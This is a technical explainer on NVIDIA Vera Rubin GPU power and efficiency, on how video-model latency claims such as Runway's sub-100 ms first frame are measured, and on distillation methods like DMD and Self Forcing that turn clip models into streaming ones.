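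Suppose a denoising pass on a B200 spends 80 percent of its time on matrix multiplication in FP8 and 20 percent on operations limited by memory. At the rated speeds, Rubin would do the multiplication 3.5 times as fast and the rest 2.4 times as fast, making the whole pass about 3.2 times as fast. With the same split in BF16, the pass would be only 1.7 times as fast. Compared with an H100, Rubin would be about 8 times as fast in FP8 and 4.3 times as fast in BF16. These estimates assume equally good software on every chip, but Rubin's software wasn't yet as good in January.

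The links between GPUs matter when one GPU is too slow for a live stream. Engineers can then use tensor parallelism, which splits each layer of the model across several GPUs that work on the same input together. The GPUs must combine their partial results after most steps, and none can continue until this is done.

One set of results for a latent frame of 1,500 positions, with 5,000 numbers at each, takes up 15 MB in 16-bit format. Sending it once takes about 10 microseconds over Rubin's NVLink, which carries 1.5 TB/s in each direction, and 33 microseconds on an H100. If a model exchanged results 80 times per denoising pass, the transfers would take at least 0.8 milliseconds on Rubin and 2.7 on an H100. Rubin's minimum would have been about 0.7 milliseconds at NVIDIA's original target bandwidth, so the October cut would make little difference here.

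With transfers this short, the delay before each one starts also matters. On Blackwell, the sending GPU has to wait until its data has arrived and then change a marker that the receiving GPU keeps checking. Rubin lets the receiver count the pieces of data as they arrive, which removes some of the back-and-forth messages. Ibarra and colleagues call this "a huge deal" because Blackwell's delay was several times that of Google's and Amazon's AI chips. The shorter delay would help a live video model that runs on many GPUs and has to finish a frame every few hundredths of a second.

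Memory size probably matters less for video than for the largest language models. Kimi K3, a Chinese language model with 2.8 trillion weights, needs about 1,575 GB for its weights alone in a 4.5-bit format, which would take at least six Rubin GPUs. Runway hasn't published the size of Gen-4.5, but it already ran on Hopper. A video model with 30 billion weights would fit on a single H100 even in BF16, although longer or sharper video would need more memory for intermediate results.

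### The change from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts

Thermal design power, or TDP, is the sustained power for which a manufacturer rates a chip and its cooling. A GPU with a TDP of 2.3 kW needs cooling that can continuously remove 2.3 kW of heat.

A GPU's power draw changes from moment to moment. It is low when the GPU is waiting for a request, higher when it is moving data, and usually highest when all its Tensor Cores are busy. If a program would push the GPU's average power draw above its limit, the GPU lowers its clock speed and the program slows down, as Runway found when a B200 reached its power cap.

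The 2.3 kW figure for Rubin came from unofficial sources. In *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, Tom's Hardware attributed it to the investment bank KeyBanc, by way of a social media account. According to that report, NVIDIA had originally announced 1.8 kW and then settled on 2.3 kW, while some observers had expected 2.5 kW. NVIDIA reportedly raised the power to make Rubin clearly faster than AMD's Instinct MI455X, which was expected to use about 1.7 kW.

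TweakTown's *AMD's next-gen Instinct MI450X 'forced' NVIDIA to increase TGP, memory bandwidth* gave the same power figure and named AMD as the reason. That motive is plausible, but neither outlet had confirmation from NVIDIA. Tom's Hardware took SemiAnalysis's report of faster memory as indirect support. Faster memory is consistent with a general effort to speed up the chip, but it isn't evidence for a particular power rating.

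Tom's Hardware suggested that the extra power would let the GPU keep a high clock speed during long, heavy workloads and run its memory and links faster. It could also let NVIDIA sell more of the chips it makes, because some need a higher voltage to reach the required speed.

Chu and colleagues gave a more detailed account on 25 February, explaining that 1.8 and 2.3 kW are two default settings that an operator can select in software for the same GPU. NVIDIA calls the 1.8 kW setting Max-Q and considers it the most efficient. The 2.3 kW setting, Max-P, gives the highest performance. Operators can also choose another limit below 2.3 kW.

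This is compatible with the earlier reports. NVIDIA may have planned a 1.8 kW chip, raised the maximum to 2.3 kW, and kept the original figure as a lower-power setting. NVIDIA's current specification page doesn't list a TDP, so Chu and colleagues' report is still the best evidence that the company offers both settings.

Max-P raises the power of the whole rack by about 20 percent, but performance rises by much less. According to Chu and colleagues, NVIDIA claims the GPU can reach the same peak clock speed in both settings, and therefore the same 50 petaflops. The higher limit mainly helps it stay near that speed under a heavy load. A company demonstrating live video might well choose Max-P, since a small gain in speed could matter more than the electricity bill. Runway and NVIDIA didn't publish the setting they used in March.

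### Power and energy for the whole rack

The 72 GPUs are rated at a combined 165.6 kW at 2.3 kW each, or 129.6 kW at 1.8 kW each. Chu and colleagues put the TDP of the complete rack at 180 to 220 kW, compared with 120 to 140 kW for the GB200 and GB300 Blackwell racks. They link the 220 kW figure to the 2.3 kW setting. The 180 kW figure is presumably for the 1.8 kW setting, because the difference matches the 20 percent increase they describe.

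| | GPUs at 1.8 kW | GPUs at 2.3 kW |
|---|---|---|
| 72 GPUs | 129.6 kW | 165.6 kW |
| Complete rack | 180 kW | 220 kW |
| Everything except the GPUs | 50.4 kW | 54.4 kW |

The CPUs account for a small part of the remainder when the GPUs are busy. The two GPUs and one CPU on each board share a limit of about 4.8 kW, so the CPU can use more when the GPUs need less. If each GPU takes 2.3 kW, the CPU has 0.2 kW left, and all 36 CPUs together would draw 7.2 kW. That leaves about 47 kW for the NVLink switches, network cards, power conversion losses and other equipment.

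The rack also has four power shelves that can supply 110 kW each. Their total of 440 kW exceeds the rack's consumption, so the rack can keep running if one shelf fails.

NVIDIA's plans for large data centres suggest that it doesn't expect every GPU to run at maximum power all the time. It lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt site, which leaves 2.5 kW per GPU for everything on the site. A 220 kW rack needs about 3.1 kW per GPU, not counting the cooling equipment outside the rack. The 40,000 figure depends on MaxLPS, software that moves power between GPUs and racks according to demand. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* claims that this lets operators fit up to 40 percent more GPUs into the same power budget.

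Runway and NVIDIA haven't published a power measurement for Gen-4.5 on Vera Rubin or for the March model, but the power ratings set an upper limit. If a live stream uses k GPUs for an hour, those GPUs consume at most 2.3 × k kilowatt-hours (kWh), which is 2.3 kWh for one GPU, 18.4 kWh for eight, and 165.6 kWh for all 72. The whole rack could use up to 220 kWh in that hour with every GPU at its limit.

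The energy per viewer could be lower if several streams shared the same GPUs. But the switches and other equipment need power even when most of the rack is idle, so multiplying the number of busy GPUs by 2.3 kW would leave out some of the power that a small demonstration uses on a full rack.

A live model also has to keep generating on the GPU for as long as the user is watching. Once Gen-4.5 has made a clip, people can watch it any number of times without using the GPU again.

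### Performance per watt

The published tests of Rubin's energy efficiency in 2026 used language models. Companies measure tokens generated per second for each megawatt of power, and the result depends strongly on how fast the system has to respond to each user.

In July, NVIDIA announced that CoreWeave had measured 10 times as many tokens per megawatt on Vera Rubin as on the GB200 rack, running the language model DeepSeek R1. Ibarra and colleagues showed that this figure applies at about 150 tokens per second per user and relies on GB200 results from 2025. Using results from July 2026, they found that Rubin was about twice as efficient as the newer GB300 rack at up to 100 tokens per second and about four times as efficient at 200. At 300, it was 5.4 times as efficient, but mainly because the GB300 could barely reach that speed.

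At Hot Chips, NVIDIA presented gains of 10 to 30 times over the GB300 for the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The test simulated AI agents working with inputs of more than 140,000 tokens, a task that benefits from Rubin's fast memory.

NVIDIA has also reported that the GB300 rack delivers up to 25 times Hopper's performance per watt on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 20 times on GLM5.1 and 10 times on Kimi K2.6. These are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many smaller networks, often on different GPUs, so they benefit greatly from having 72 GPUs on fast links instead of eight. Software also affects performance per watt, which NVIDIA wrote had improved up to fivefold on DeepSeek V4 in one month.

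There is little reason to expect the same multiples for video, which depends more on arithmetic and less on memory bandwidth. A rough alternative is to divide each GPU's dense FP8 rating in the table by its power rating. The H100 delivers 2.8 petaflops per kilowatt, the B200 4.2 and Rubin 7.6. By this measure, Rubin is about 2.7 times as efficient as the H100 and 1.8 times as efficient as the B200.

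The order changes in BF16, where the B200 leads with 2.1 petaflops per kilowatt, followed by Rubin with 1.7 at its 2.3 kW setting and the H100 with 1.4. Rubin's real efficiency could be better, because a BF16 video model may not draw the full 2.3 kW. But if Runway kept Gen-4.5 in BF16 when moving it to Rubin, the new machine may have made clips faster while saving little or no energy per clip compared with Blackwell.

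## What "first frame in under 100 milliseconds" measures

The March figure of under 100 milliseconds is a time to first frame, the delay between a request and the first video frame generated in response. It does not measure how smoothly the video continues or how quickly it follows later directions.

### Other ways to time a video model

People often confuse time to first frame with four other quantities:

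- **Sustained frame rate** is the number of frames the system makes per second for as long as the stream lasts. Real-time generation at 24 frames per second requires a new frame every 41.7 milliseconds on average.
- **Response delay** is the time between a new direction, typed while the video is already playing, and the first frame that shows its effect.
- **Session start-up time** is the time the system needs to get ready for a new user, for example by processing the picture that the user wants to animate.
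- **Total time** is how long the user waits for a finished clip.

A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. *FastFrames* (Chou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple, gives the example of a model that makes 30 frames together in one second. Its frame rate is 30 per second, but the user waits a full second to see anything. A stream can also average 24 frames per second and still stutter. The survey *Accelerating Inference in Diffusion and Flow-Matching Models* (2026) treats this uneven frame timing, or jitter, as a separate measure.

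### Adding up the delay

The wait for the first frame is a sum of several steps:

time to first frame = network + prompt encoding + (number of passes × time per pass) + decoding + display

Network time covers the request's trip to the server and the frame's trip back. Prompt encoding turns the typed words into numbers the model can use. Display time includes the wait for the screen's next refresh, up to 17 milliseconds on an ordinary 60-hertz screen. When the service is busy, the request also waits for a free GPU.

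The table shows the calculation with invented numbers. The clip model, from the earlier example, takes 40 passes of half a second each to make a ten-second clip at 24 frames per second. The streaming model makes four frames at a time.

| Step | Clip model | Streaming model |
|---|---|---|
| Network, both ways | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| Prompt encoding | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Denoising | 40 × 500 = 20,000 ms | 4 × 15 = 60 ms |
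| Decoding | 2,000 ms | 20 ms |
| Display | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| **Time to first frame** | **22,070 ms** | **150 ms** |

The streaming model shows its first frame about 147 times sooner than the clip model, but its advantage is much smaller for a finished clip. To make all 240 frames, it would need 60 rounds of 80 milliseconds, or about 4.9 seconds with the other steps included. That is 4.5 times as fast as the clip model.

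PhotoWorkout compared the March model's first-frame time of 100 milliseconds with 15 to 60 seconds per clip for OpenAI's Sora and 30 to 120 seconds for Google's Veo. The comparison is fair for someone who wants to know how soon anything will appear, but it greatly exaggerates the difference for someone who needs the whole clip.

The response delay is how long a changed prompt takes to affect the video. The clip model has to start over, which takes another 22 seconds. The streaming model can use the new prompt in its next round, but a video player usually keeps some finished frames in reserve to cover slow moments. With eight frames in reserve, a third of a second of old video plays before the change can show. If the model had already begun another four frames, the delay grows to about half a second. This model would therefore start in 150 milliseconds but take two or three times as long to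 respond to a new prompt.

Decoding can take longer than denoising. Chou and colleagues timed Causal Forcing++, a small streaming model, on a B200, and it took 272 milliseconds to respond. The two denoising passes took 83 milliseconds, updating the KV cache took 42, and the decoder took 147. A company that quoted only the denoising time would leave out most of the delay.

### Cases that complicate the definition

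In its September article, Runway wrote that the user of its real-time method chooses a first frame and a caption, and the model generates the video from there. The March model may have worked the same way, since a New Atlas photo caption describes the demonstration as going "from a still image to video on demand".

The clock should run until the first frame the model generates, because showing users a picture they have just supplied requires no generation. Even this may be too early, because a frame set a twenty-fourth of a second after the starting picture looks almost identical to it. Chou and colleagues instead stop the clock at the first frame that shows the effect of the user's input, such as a hand beginning to move after the user types "wave".

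The average time per frame can also be shorter than the time to the first frame, because many streaming models make several frames at once. In Causal Forcing++, each latent frame becomes four visible ones. If a round takes 160 milliseconds, the average is 40 milliseconds per frame, but the first frame still takes the full 160. In May, Runway (2026) published an average of this kind for Runway Characters, its product for live conversation with a generated character. It divided a 151-millisecond round of denoising by four to get an "effective" 37 milliseconds of model time per frame.

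A model can take longer per frame and still show its first frame sooner. *Stream-DiffVSR* (2025), a paper on sharpening low-resolution video, compares its system of the same name with FlashVSR-Tiny. FlashVSR-Tiny averaged 0.157 seconds per frame but processed six frames together, so the first one took 0.942 seconds. Stream-DiffVSR took 0.243 seconds per frame but processed frames one at a time, so its first frame was ready in that time.

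The effect grows with the size of the group. *StreamDiffusionV2* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a model with 1.3 billion weights would take 5.31 seconds to show its first frame if it processed 81 frames together on one H100 at 480p. In the paper's formula, the delay is proportional to the number of frames, so four frames would take about 0.26 seconds if the GPU worked as efficiently on the smaller group, which it usually doesn't.

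A fast start also doesn't guarantee a smooth stream. Suppose a model shows its first frame after 90 milliseconds and then makes 16 frames per second for a player that needs 24. After ten seconds, the player has needed 240 frames and received about 160, so the picture has frozen repeatedly. Runway engineers Agarwal, Andeer and colleagues (2026) report a similar rate in *Runway Characters*. The product's launch software made only 16.4 frames per second when they ran it on half the GPUs it was launched with.

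The first frames of a stream can be unusually quick to generate. An autoregressive model's KV cache is empty at the start, so the model has less to read for early frames than for later ones. For this reason, Chou and colleagues time streaming models only once the cache is full. They note that the published delay for another model, Self-Forcing, is an average that includes the faster early frames. The time to first frame of a new stream falls entirely within this faster period.

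Finally, engineers often prepare a session before they start the clock. *LiveAudio* (2026), a paper on generating sound for live video, opens the model's session first and starts timing when the video stream begins. This is reasonable for comparing models, but a new customer has to wait for the preparation too. A new Runway Characters session takes 5.4 to 9.9 seconds to release its first frames, even on a server that has already finished a warm-up of several minutes. Runway and NVIDIA had good reason to warm up the system before a conference demonstration, so the March figure probably excludes this delay.

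### What is known about the March figure

Runway and NVIDIA may have given more technical detail at the conference, but little of it reached the press.

| Detail | What the press reported | What the reports leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Under 100 ms from prompt to first frame | Where the clock started and stopped, and whether this was a typical or a best result |
| Picture size | "HD" | Width and height in pixels |
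| Frame rate | Frames stream continuously | Frames per second, and for how long |
| Hardware | A Vera Rubin system with 72 GPUs | The number of GPUs working on the stream |
| Starting point | A photo caption mentions a still image | Whether the system had processed the image beforehand |
| Model | New and unnamed | Its size, number format and number of denoising passes |

The result depends most on where the time is measured. In the invented example above, the streaming model's user waits 150 milliseconds, but the server takes only 90 of those to encode the prompt, denoise and decode. An engineer measuring only server time could truthfully say that the system delivers its first frame in under 100 milliseconds.

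The March measurement probably excluded the delay of an ordinary internet connection. In its May article on Characters, Runway allowed 200 milliseconds in each direction for the network between the user and the server, depending on the quality of the connection. A measurement that included such a connection could not be below 100 milliseconds. Either the measurement was taken on the server, or the demonstration computer had a very short network path to it. In either case, a customer at home would probably have waited longer.

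It is also unclear when the measurement began. New Atlas's phrase "from prompt to first frame" suggests the time needed to start a new stream. PhotoWorkout took the figure to be a response delay, meaning that a character begins responding almost instantly after someone enters a prompt. The team could have measured either one, since the woman in the pictures published by PetaPixel kept responding to new directions.

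Published delays for live video systems are often this hard to compare. Agarwal and colleagues collected figures for talking characters and found that they seldom covered the same interval, and that some papers gave a latency without defining it. Their own product's median delay is 0.29, 0.49 or 2.13 seconds, depending on where the measurement starts and ends.

Whether a model meets the 100-millisecond mark can depend on which resolution counts as "HD". The smaller FastFrames model responds in 36 milliseconds on one B200 at 832 × 480 pixels, but takes 127 milliseconds at 1280 × 720, the smallest size usually sold as HD. The larger frame has 2.3 times as many pixels and takes 3.5 times as long. Runway uses the term loosely, describing Characters as HD video although its frames are 704 × 1088, about 17 percent fewer pixels than 1280 × 720. A full-HD frame, at 1920 × 1080, has 2.7 times as many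 pixels as a Characters frame.

The number of GPUs can make as large a difference. The bigger FastFrames model, with 14 billion weights, takes 158 milliseconds to respond on one B200 and 45 on eight. If the March model needed eight GPUs to get below 100 milliseconds, one NVL72 rack could serve nine viewers at a time, but only one if the model needed all 72.

The delay doesn't determine the frame rate either. A model that made one frame every 100 milliseconds would produce ten frames per second, too few for smooth video. If it made four frames at a time, the same delay would allow 40 per second. PetaPixel's report of continuous streaming suggests that the March model kept up with playback, but nobody published a measured frame rate.

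### Why 100 milliseconds matters to a viewer

The 100-millisecond mark is an old rule in computer system design. In 1968 IBM researcher Robert Miller recommended that a computer acknowledge a key press within a tenth of a second. The usability expert Jakob Nielsen later popularised the same figure as roughly the limit for a response to feel instantaneous. Within that limit, the result seems like a direct effect of the user's own action rather than something they asked the computer for and had to wait for.

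People can notice delays shorter than 100 milliseconds. Chou and colleagues cite three studies, of drawing with a pen, using a touchscreen and moving a mouse, that together put the detection threshold at roughly 50 to 60 milliseconds, so they set a target of 50 milliseconds for their own model. By that standard, a system that takes 90 milliseconds has a small but noticeable lag.

The stricter threshold probably matters less for the March demonstration. People in the three studies could compare the movement on the screen with the movement of their own hand. Someone who types "turn to the left" has just spent a second or more typing and has no matching hand movement to compare with the video. A 100-millisecond delay would be easier to notice if the user were steering a camera with a joystick.

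People leave an average gap of 208 milliseconds between turns in conversation, according to research cited by Agarwal and colleagues, so a generated character doesn't need to answer within 100 milliseconds to seem natural. Lip movements need more precise timing, because viewers can detect a mismatch when the sound runs 45 milliseconds ahead of the picture or 125 milliseconds behind it. A fast first frame doesn't help to meet that limit, which concerns only the timing of the sound relative to the picture.

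Chou and colleagues also tested whether users notice a faster response. Participants steered a camera through a generated scene, trying to match a target image within 30 seconds. They used two versions of the same model without knowing which was which. The original version takes at least 842 milliseconds to react to a key press, and the accelerated one takes at least 52. In 72 percent of the 74 responses, participants judged the accelerated version more responsive, and in 9 percent they chose the original.

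Participants got about equally close to the target image with the slower and faster versions, though, and only 47 percent found the faster one more controllable. The study compared a very slow response with a very fast one, so it can't show whether users would notice the difference between, say, 90 and 150 milliseconds.

News reports mostly explained the March figure by comparing it with a blink, which New Atlas said lasts 100 to 400 milliseconds. On those numbers, PhotoWorkout was right that the model is "faster than a human blink", while PetaPixel's "literal blink of an eye" fits only the quickest blinks. But the length of a blink has little to do with how well people notice a delay. RCTV placed the demonstration "at the floor of human perception", which is wrong if people can detect delays about half as long. At 24 frames per second, two or three frames pass in 100 milliseconds.

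## How a clip-making model is retrained to stream frames

Gen-4.5 finishes all its frames together, so it can't stream live video until engineers retrain it to finish them one after another. Runway described its method for doing this in September 2026 but gave no equations or test results. The method closely resembles published research that includes both.

### Why full attention prevents streaming

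Most modern video models are transformers, the type of neural network also used in chatbots. A video transformer divides each latent frame into small patches, or tokens. Its attention layers update each token with information from other tokens, using weights the network calculates. Runway describes its clip models as "full-attention" models, meaning that each token uses information from every frame in the clip. If a ball rolls behind a sofa and out the other side, its position in the first frame can still shift slightly on the second-to-last pass because the later frames are still changing.

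Causal attention blocks information from later frames. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models*, do this with a mask, a grid of ones and zeros:

M(i, j) = 1 if ⌊j/k⌋ ≤ ⌊i/k⌋, and 0 otherwise

Here i and j are frame numbers starting from 0, k is the number of latent frames the model makes together, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Frame i can use information from frame j only when the mask is 1. With k = 5, frame 7 can use frames 0 to 9 but not frame 10. Runway's method works frame by frame, so k = 1.

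A causal model treats a video as a chain of smaller predictions:

p(f₁, f₂, …, f_N | c) = p(f₁ | c) × p(f₂ | f₁, c) × … × p(f_N | f₁, …, f_N₋₁, c)

The f's are latent frames, c is the caption, and the vertical bar means "given". Each prediction depends only on frames the model has already made. Later predictions cannot change f₁, so the decoder can turn it into visible frames immediately.

The main benefit of the mask is that the frames finish one after another. It doesn't save much arithmetic, since causal attention over 30 frames still covers 465 pairs of frames, about half of the 900 that full attention covers.

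Engineers can't simply apply the mask to a finished model, because its weights rely on information from later frames. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned a full-attention model with the mask in place, but the result was still much worse than the original, and its picture quality fell quickly as the video went on. Runway wrote that its architecture "adapts cleanly" to generating frames in order, but published no scores to support this.

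### The stages of Runway's method

Runway retrains the model in three stages. Two of the stages take their names from reinforcement learning, where a "policy" is the way a model behaves. On-policy training uses material the model has just generated, and off-policy training uses material from elsewhere.

| Stage | Earlier frames the model works from | Passes per frame | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
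| Teacher forcing | Real video | Many | Make the model generate in order |
| Off-policy distillation | Real video | A few | Make it fast |
| On-policy distillation | Its own output | A few | Stop small errors from growing |

The finished model continues from the user's first frame and keeps every latent frame it has generated as context for the next one. The video and audio decoders also work in order, so they can output each piece as soon as it is ready.

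### Teacher forcing

In teacher forcing, the model is trained to generate the next frame of a real video from the real frames before it. The "teacher" here is the real video, not the teacher network that Runway uses later for distillation.

The model learns by flow matching, with the mixture x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε. The standard training objective, adapted to one frame at a time, is

L(θ) = E ‖ v_θ(x_t, t, h, c) − (ε − x₀) ‖²

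- x₀ is now a single clean latent frame. As before, ε is the noise, t the noise level and x_t the noisy mixture.
- h stands for the real frames before this one, and c for the caption.
- v_θ is the network's estimate of the direction from the clean frame to the noise, and θ stands for its weights.
- ‖ ‖² is the squared error, added up over all the numbers in the frame, and E is the average over many videos, noise samples and noise levels.

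If a single number in the frame has a clean value of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.4, its noisy value at t = 0.5 is 0.2, and the correct direction is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. If the network estimates −1.0, the squared error is 0.04. Removing all the noise with that estimate would give 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.7 instead of 0.8. Training changes the weights to reduce such errors.

A full-attention model trains on almost the same objective, but without h, and x₀ is the whole clip instead of one frame.

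Teacher forcing is efficient because all the real frames are available from the start. The model can train on every frame of a clip at once, with the mask hiding later frames from earlier ones.

Research supports Runway's choice of teacher forcing over the main alternative, diffusion forcing, which adds a different random amount of noise to each frame, so that the model works from noisy context. *Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on VBench, a set of automatic tests of video quality and how well a video matches its prompt. Among models that made one latent frame at a time in many passes, teacher forcing scored 80.34 and diffusion forcing 77.24. *Causal Forcing* (2026) also found teacher forcing better for this stage, both in theory and in tests.

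### Distillation to a few passes

After teacher forcing, the model generates frames in order but is still too slow. If one pass for four visible frames takes 15 milliseconds, 40 passes take 600 milliseconds, but the four frames play in 167 milliseconds at 24 frames per second.

Distillation trains a fast student model to match the output of a slow teacher. One simple method is to train the student to copy the teacher's finished video for each sample of starting noise. With a squared-error objective, this tends to produce blurry video, because a student that makes only a few passes often can't reproduce every detail.

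Distribution matching distillation (DMD) avoids this by comparing the two models' output as a whole. The student can make a different video from the teacher, as long as it is the kind of video the teacher would make, in about the right proportions. Researchers developed DMD for still images, and Yin and colleagues extended it to video. Runway uses it with three networks:

- The teacher is a full-attention model. Its weights are frozen, which means they don't change during training.
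- The student is the causal model. It is the only one of the three that runs when a customer uses the finished product.
- The critic is a diffusion model that keeps training on the student's latest videos, so its estimates reflect what the student currently makes.

In each round, the student generates a video in a few passes, and the training software mixes random noise into it. The teacher and the critic each estimate the clean video from this noisy version. The teacher's estimate leans towards good videos, and the critic's leans towards the videos the student usually makes. The software then adjusts the student so that its output moves in the direction from the critic's estimate to the teacher's. Finally, the critic trains on the student's new output.

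Mathematically, DMD tries to reduce the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's:

KL(p_student ‖ p_teacher) = E[log p_student(y) − log p_teacher(y)]

The average E is over videos y that the student makes. Nobody can calculate these probabilities directly for a video, but training only requires the slope of their logarithms. This slope is the score, s(y, t) = ∇ log p_t(y), which gives the direction in which a small change would make a noisy video more probable. A diffusion model's noise estimate can be converted into a score with simple arithmetic. The gradient for the student's weights is then approximately

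∇_φ L ≈ −E[ w_t · (s_teacher(y_t, t) − s_critic(y_t, t)) · ∂y/∂φ ]

- φ stands for the student's weights, and y is the video it generated.
- y_t is the same video after the software has mixed in noise at level t.
- s_teacher and s_critic are the scores from the teacher and the critic.
- ∂y/∂φ describes how the video would change if each weight changed slightly.
- w_t is a factor that sets how much each noise level counts.

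With flow matching, the difference between the scores equals (1 − t)/t² times the difference between the two clean estimates, so the procedure can compare the estimates.

The critic prevents the student's videos from all becoming alike. Suppose the teacher's skies have an average brightness of 0.5, the student's average 0.7, and both vary by the same amount. At a noise level where each network's estimate falls halfway between the sky it receives and its own average, two of the student's skies would give these results:

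| Student's sky | Teacher's estimate | Critic's estimate | Teacher minus critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 | −0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.75 | −0.10 |

The correction darkens both skies equally, so the difference between them stays the same. Without the critic, training would darken the first sky by 0.05 and the second by 0.15, and repeated rounds would move every sky towards 0.5. Once the student's distribution matches the teacher's, the two estimates are equal and the correction is zero.

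A full-attention teacher can train a causal student because DMD only requires the teacher to assess finished videos, not generate them in the same order. Yin and colleagues tested both types of teacher, and the student with the full-attention teacher scored 94.7 for temporal quality and 64.4 for frame quality, compared with 91.9 and 61.7 for the student with a causal teacher. The causal teacher's own videos got worse over time, and training passed this fault on to its student.

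Runway begins with off-policy distillation, in which the student predicts each frame from real earlier frames. This uses less memory and time because the student doesn't have to generate a long video in every round. Runway calls it an efficient start but says most of the improvement comes from the on-policy stage.

### How small errors grow

A model trained only with real video frames as context must, when it generates a video, continue from frames it made itself, which contain small faults that weren't in its training data. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and Krea, which makes AI image and video tools, describes it as a "key flaw" in earlier training methods.

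A simple model shows how much difference it can make. Let e_n be the brightness error in latent frame n, on a scale where 255 is full brightness:

e_n = a × e_n₋₁ + b

Here b is the new error the model makes in each frame, and a is how much of the previous error carries over. The model exaggerates errors in its context if a is above 1 and partly corrects them if a is below 1. The table assumes b = 0.2, no error at the start, and six latent frames per second.

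| Time | a = 1.05 | a = 1 | a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second (6 latent frames) | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 seconds (24) | 8.9 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| 10 seconds (60) | 70.7 | 12.0 | 1.0 |

After ten seconds, one model's video is badly overexposed and another's has an error too small to notice. But teacher forcing would give all three the same training error, because the context is always a real frame. That makes e_n₋₁ zero, so only b contributes to the error and training does nothing to push a below 1.

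Real errors involve colour, shape and movement as well as brightness, and they don't grow this regularly, but the basic pattern does appear in experiments. *Conditional Residual Prediction* (2026) compared videos generated from real context with videos that a model continued from its own output. Quality stayed roughly stable with real context, but fell from one group of frames to the next when the model used its own output.

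Runway similarly writes that small faults in one frame "snowball to become large morphs later on". It contrasts this with language models, which can use later text to correct a mistake.

### Training on the model's own output

In on-policy distillation, the student generates a whole sequence during training and uses each new latent frame as context for the next. The teacher and critic then assess the result. In the brightness example, the error at the end of the sequence now depends on *a* as well as *b*, so training favours weights that correct earlier errors.

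Huang and colleagues published a detailed version of this procedure. Their student makes four passes through the network for each frame, and calculating how every pass in a video affected the final result would take too much memory. For each training video, the software therefore picks a random pass number, stops every frame at that pass, and calculates weight changes only for that pass. It also ignores how changing a weight would affect the result through earlier frames. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these shortcuts may make it harder for the model to learn connections over long periods.

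They also measured how much the choice of context matters. This table lists VBench total scores for models that all used four passes and DMD.

| Context during training | Three latent frames at a time | One latent frame at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 82.32 | 78.12 |
| Real frames with added noise | 82.76 | 80.56 |
| The model's own output | 84.31 | 84.26 |

Generating one latent frame at a time triples the number of points at which errors can carry over. The model trained on real frames lost 4.2 points when it switched to single frames, while the one trained on its own output lost only 0.05. This is good evidence that on-policy training reduces error accumulation. A low-latency stream also needs single-frame generation.

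Runway found that training worked better when it started with short sequences and gradually lengthened them. An untrained student's video may be so distorted after ten seconds that it no longer resembles anything the teacher learned from, which makes the teacher's estimates a poor guide to correcting it. In a short sequence, the student's output is still close enough to normal video for the corrections to be useful. As the student improves, it can produce longer sequences that are still close enough.

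Runway describes on-policy training as equivalent to running the finished model, but this holds only up to the length of the training sequences. Huang and colleagues still saw quality fall in videos much longer than those used in training. Their model's video also flickered badly once a long stream pushed the first frame out of its limited memory, because that frame had always been available in training. They fixed the flickering by hiding the start of the video from the model when it generated the end of a training clip.

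### CausVid and Self Forcing

Most of Runway's method has clear precedents. One is CausVid, which Yin and colleagues at MIT and Adobe released in December 2024. They first trained the student to copy 1,000 videos that the teacher had made from known starting noise, then used DMD with a full-attention teacher. The student needed four passes, down from the teacher's 50.

On an H100, the teacher took 219 seconds to show the first frames of a ten-second video at 640 × 352. CausVid took 1.3 seconds, which is about 170 times faster. Cutting the passes from 50 to four accounts for a factor of 12.5. CausVid also had to finish only 16 visible frames before showing something, instead of 120, which accounts for another factor of 7.5 and brings the total to about 94. Much of the remaining difference may come from a technique that makes ordinary video models run twice per pass to follow the prompt more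 closely. Distillation can build the effect of this technique into the student, so that it runs only once per pass.

Generation speed rose less, by a factor of about 16, from 0.6 to 9.4 frames per second. That was still below the video's playback speed of 12. CausVid's videos flickered more and varied less than the teacher's, and a 14-minute example became slightly overexposed.

CausVid trained its student with noisy real frames as context. Self Forcing, a June 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues, argued that DMD was therefore correcting different videos from the ones the student would produce in use. It had the student generate its own context during training, as Runway later did in its on-policy stage.

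Self Forcing started from Wan2.1, an open video model with 1.3 billion weights. On one H100 at 832 × 480, Wan2.1 took 103 seconds to show its first frame. The Self Forcing version took 0.69 seconds when it made three latent frames at a time, and it generated 17 frames per second, just above the video's playback rate of 16. Making one latent frame at a time reduced the delay to 0.45 seconds but cut the rate to 8.9 frames per second, too slow for live playback. Both versions scored about the same on VBench as Wan2.1, which scored 84.26.

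The on-policy stage took about an hour and a half on 64 H100s. All of CausVid's training took about two days on the same number. Runway's models are probably much larger than Wan2.1 and would need more computing time, but this type of retraining can still take much less than training a video model from scratch.

Runway's engineers cite CausVid and Self Forcing in their paper on Runway Characters, though the company's September article mentions neither. Like Runway, *Causal-rCM*, published in June 2026, puts a stage with real context before on-policy training. Its method is openly available, and the paper notes that an earlier model, APT2, used the same order.

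### Improvements in 2026

According to *Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026), the streaming model Causal Forcing++ can generate single latent frames in one or two passes, compared with four in CausVid and Self Forcing. Agarwal and colleagues measured 159 milliseconds for the four passes that produce each latent frame in Runway Characters. At the same speed per pass, two would take about 80 milliseconds and one about 40. To use fewer passes, Runway would have to distil the model again and might lose some picture quality.

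*Causal Forcing* addresses a problem with the copying stage that CausVid and Self Forcing use before DMD. A full-attention teacher makes each frame using the starting noise of all the frames. If two of its videos had the same noise in frame 1 but different noise in frame 2, their first frames could still differ. A causal student can't use the noise from frame 2 when it makes frame 1, so it has two correct answers for the same input, and training pushes it towards their average, which is blurry.

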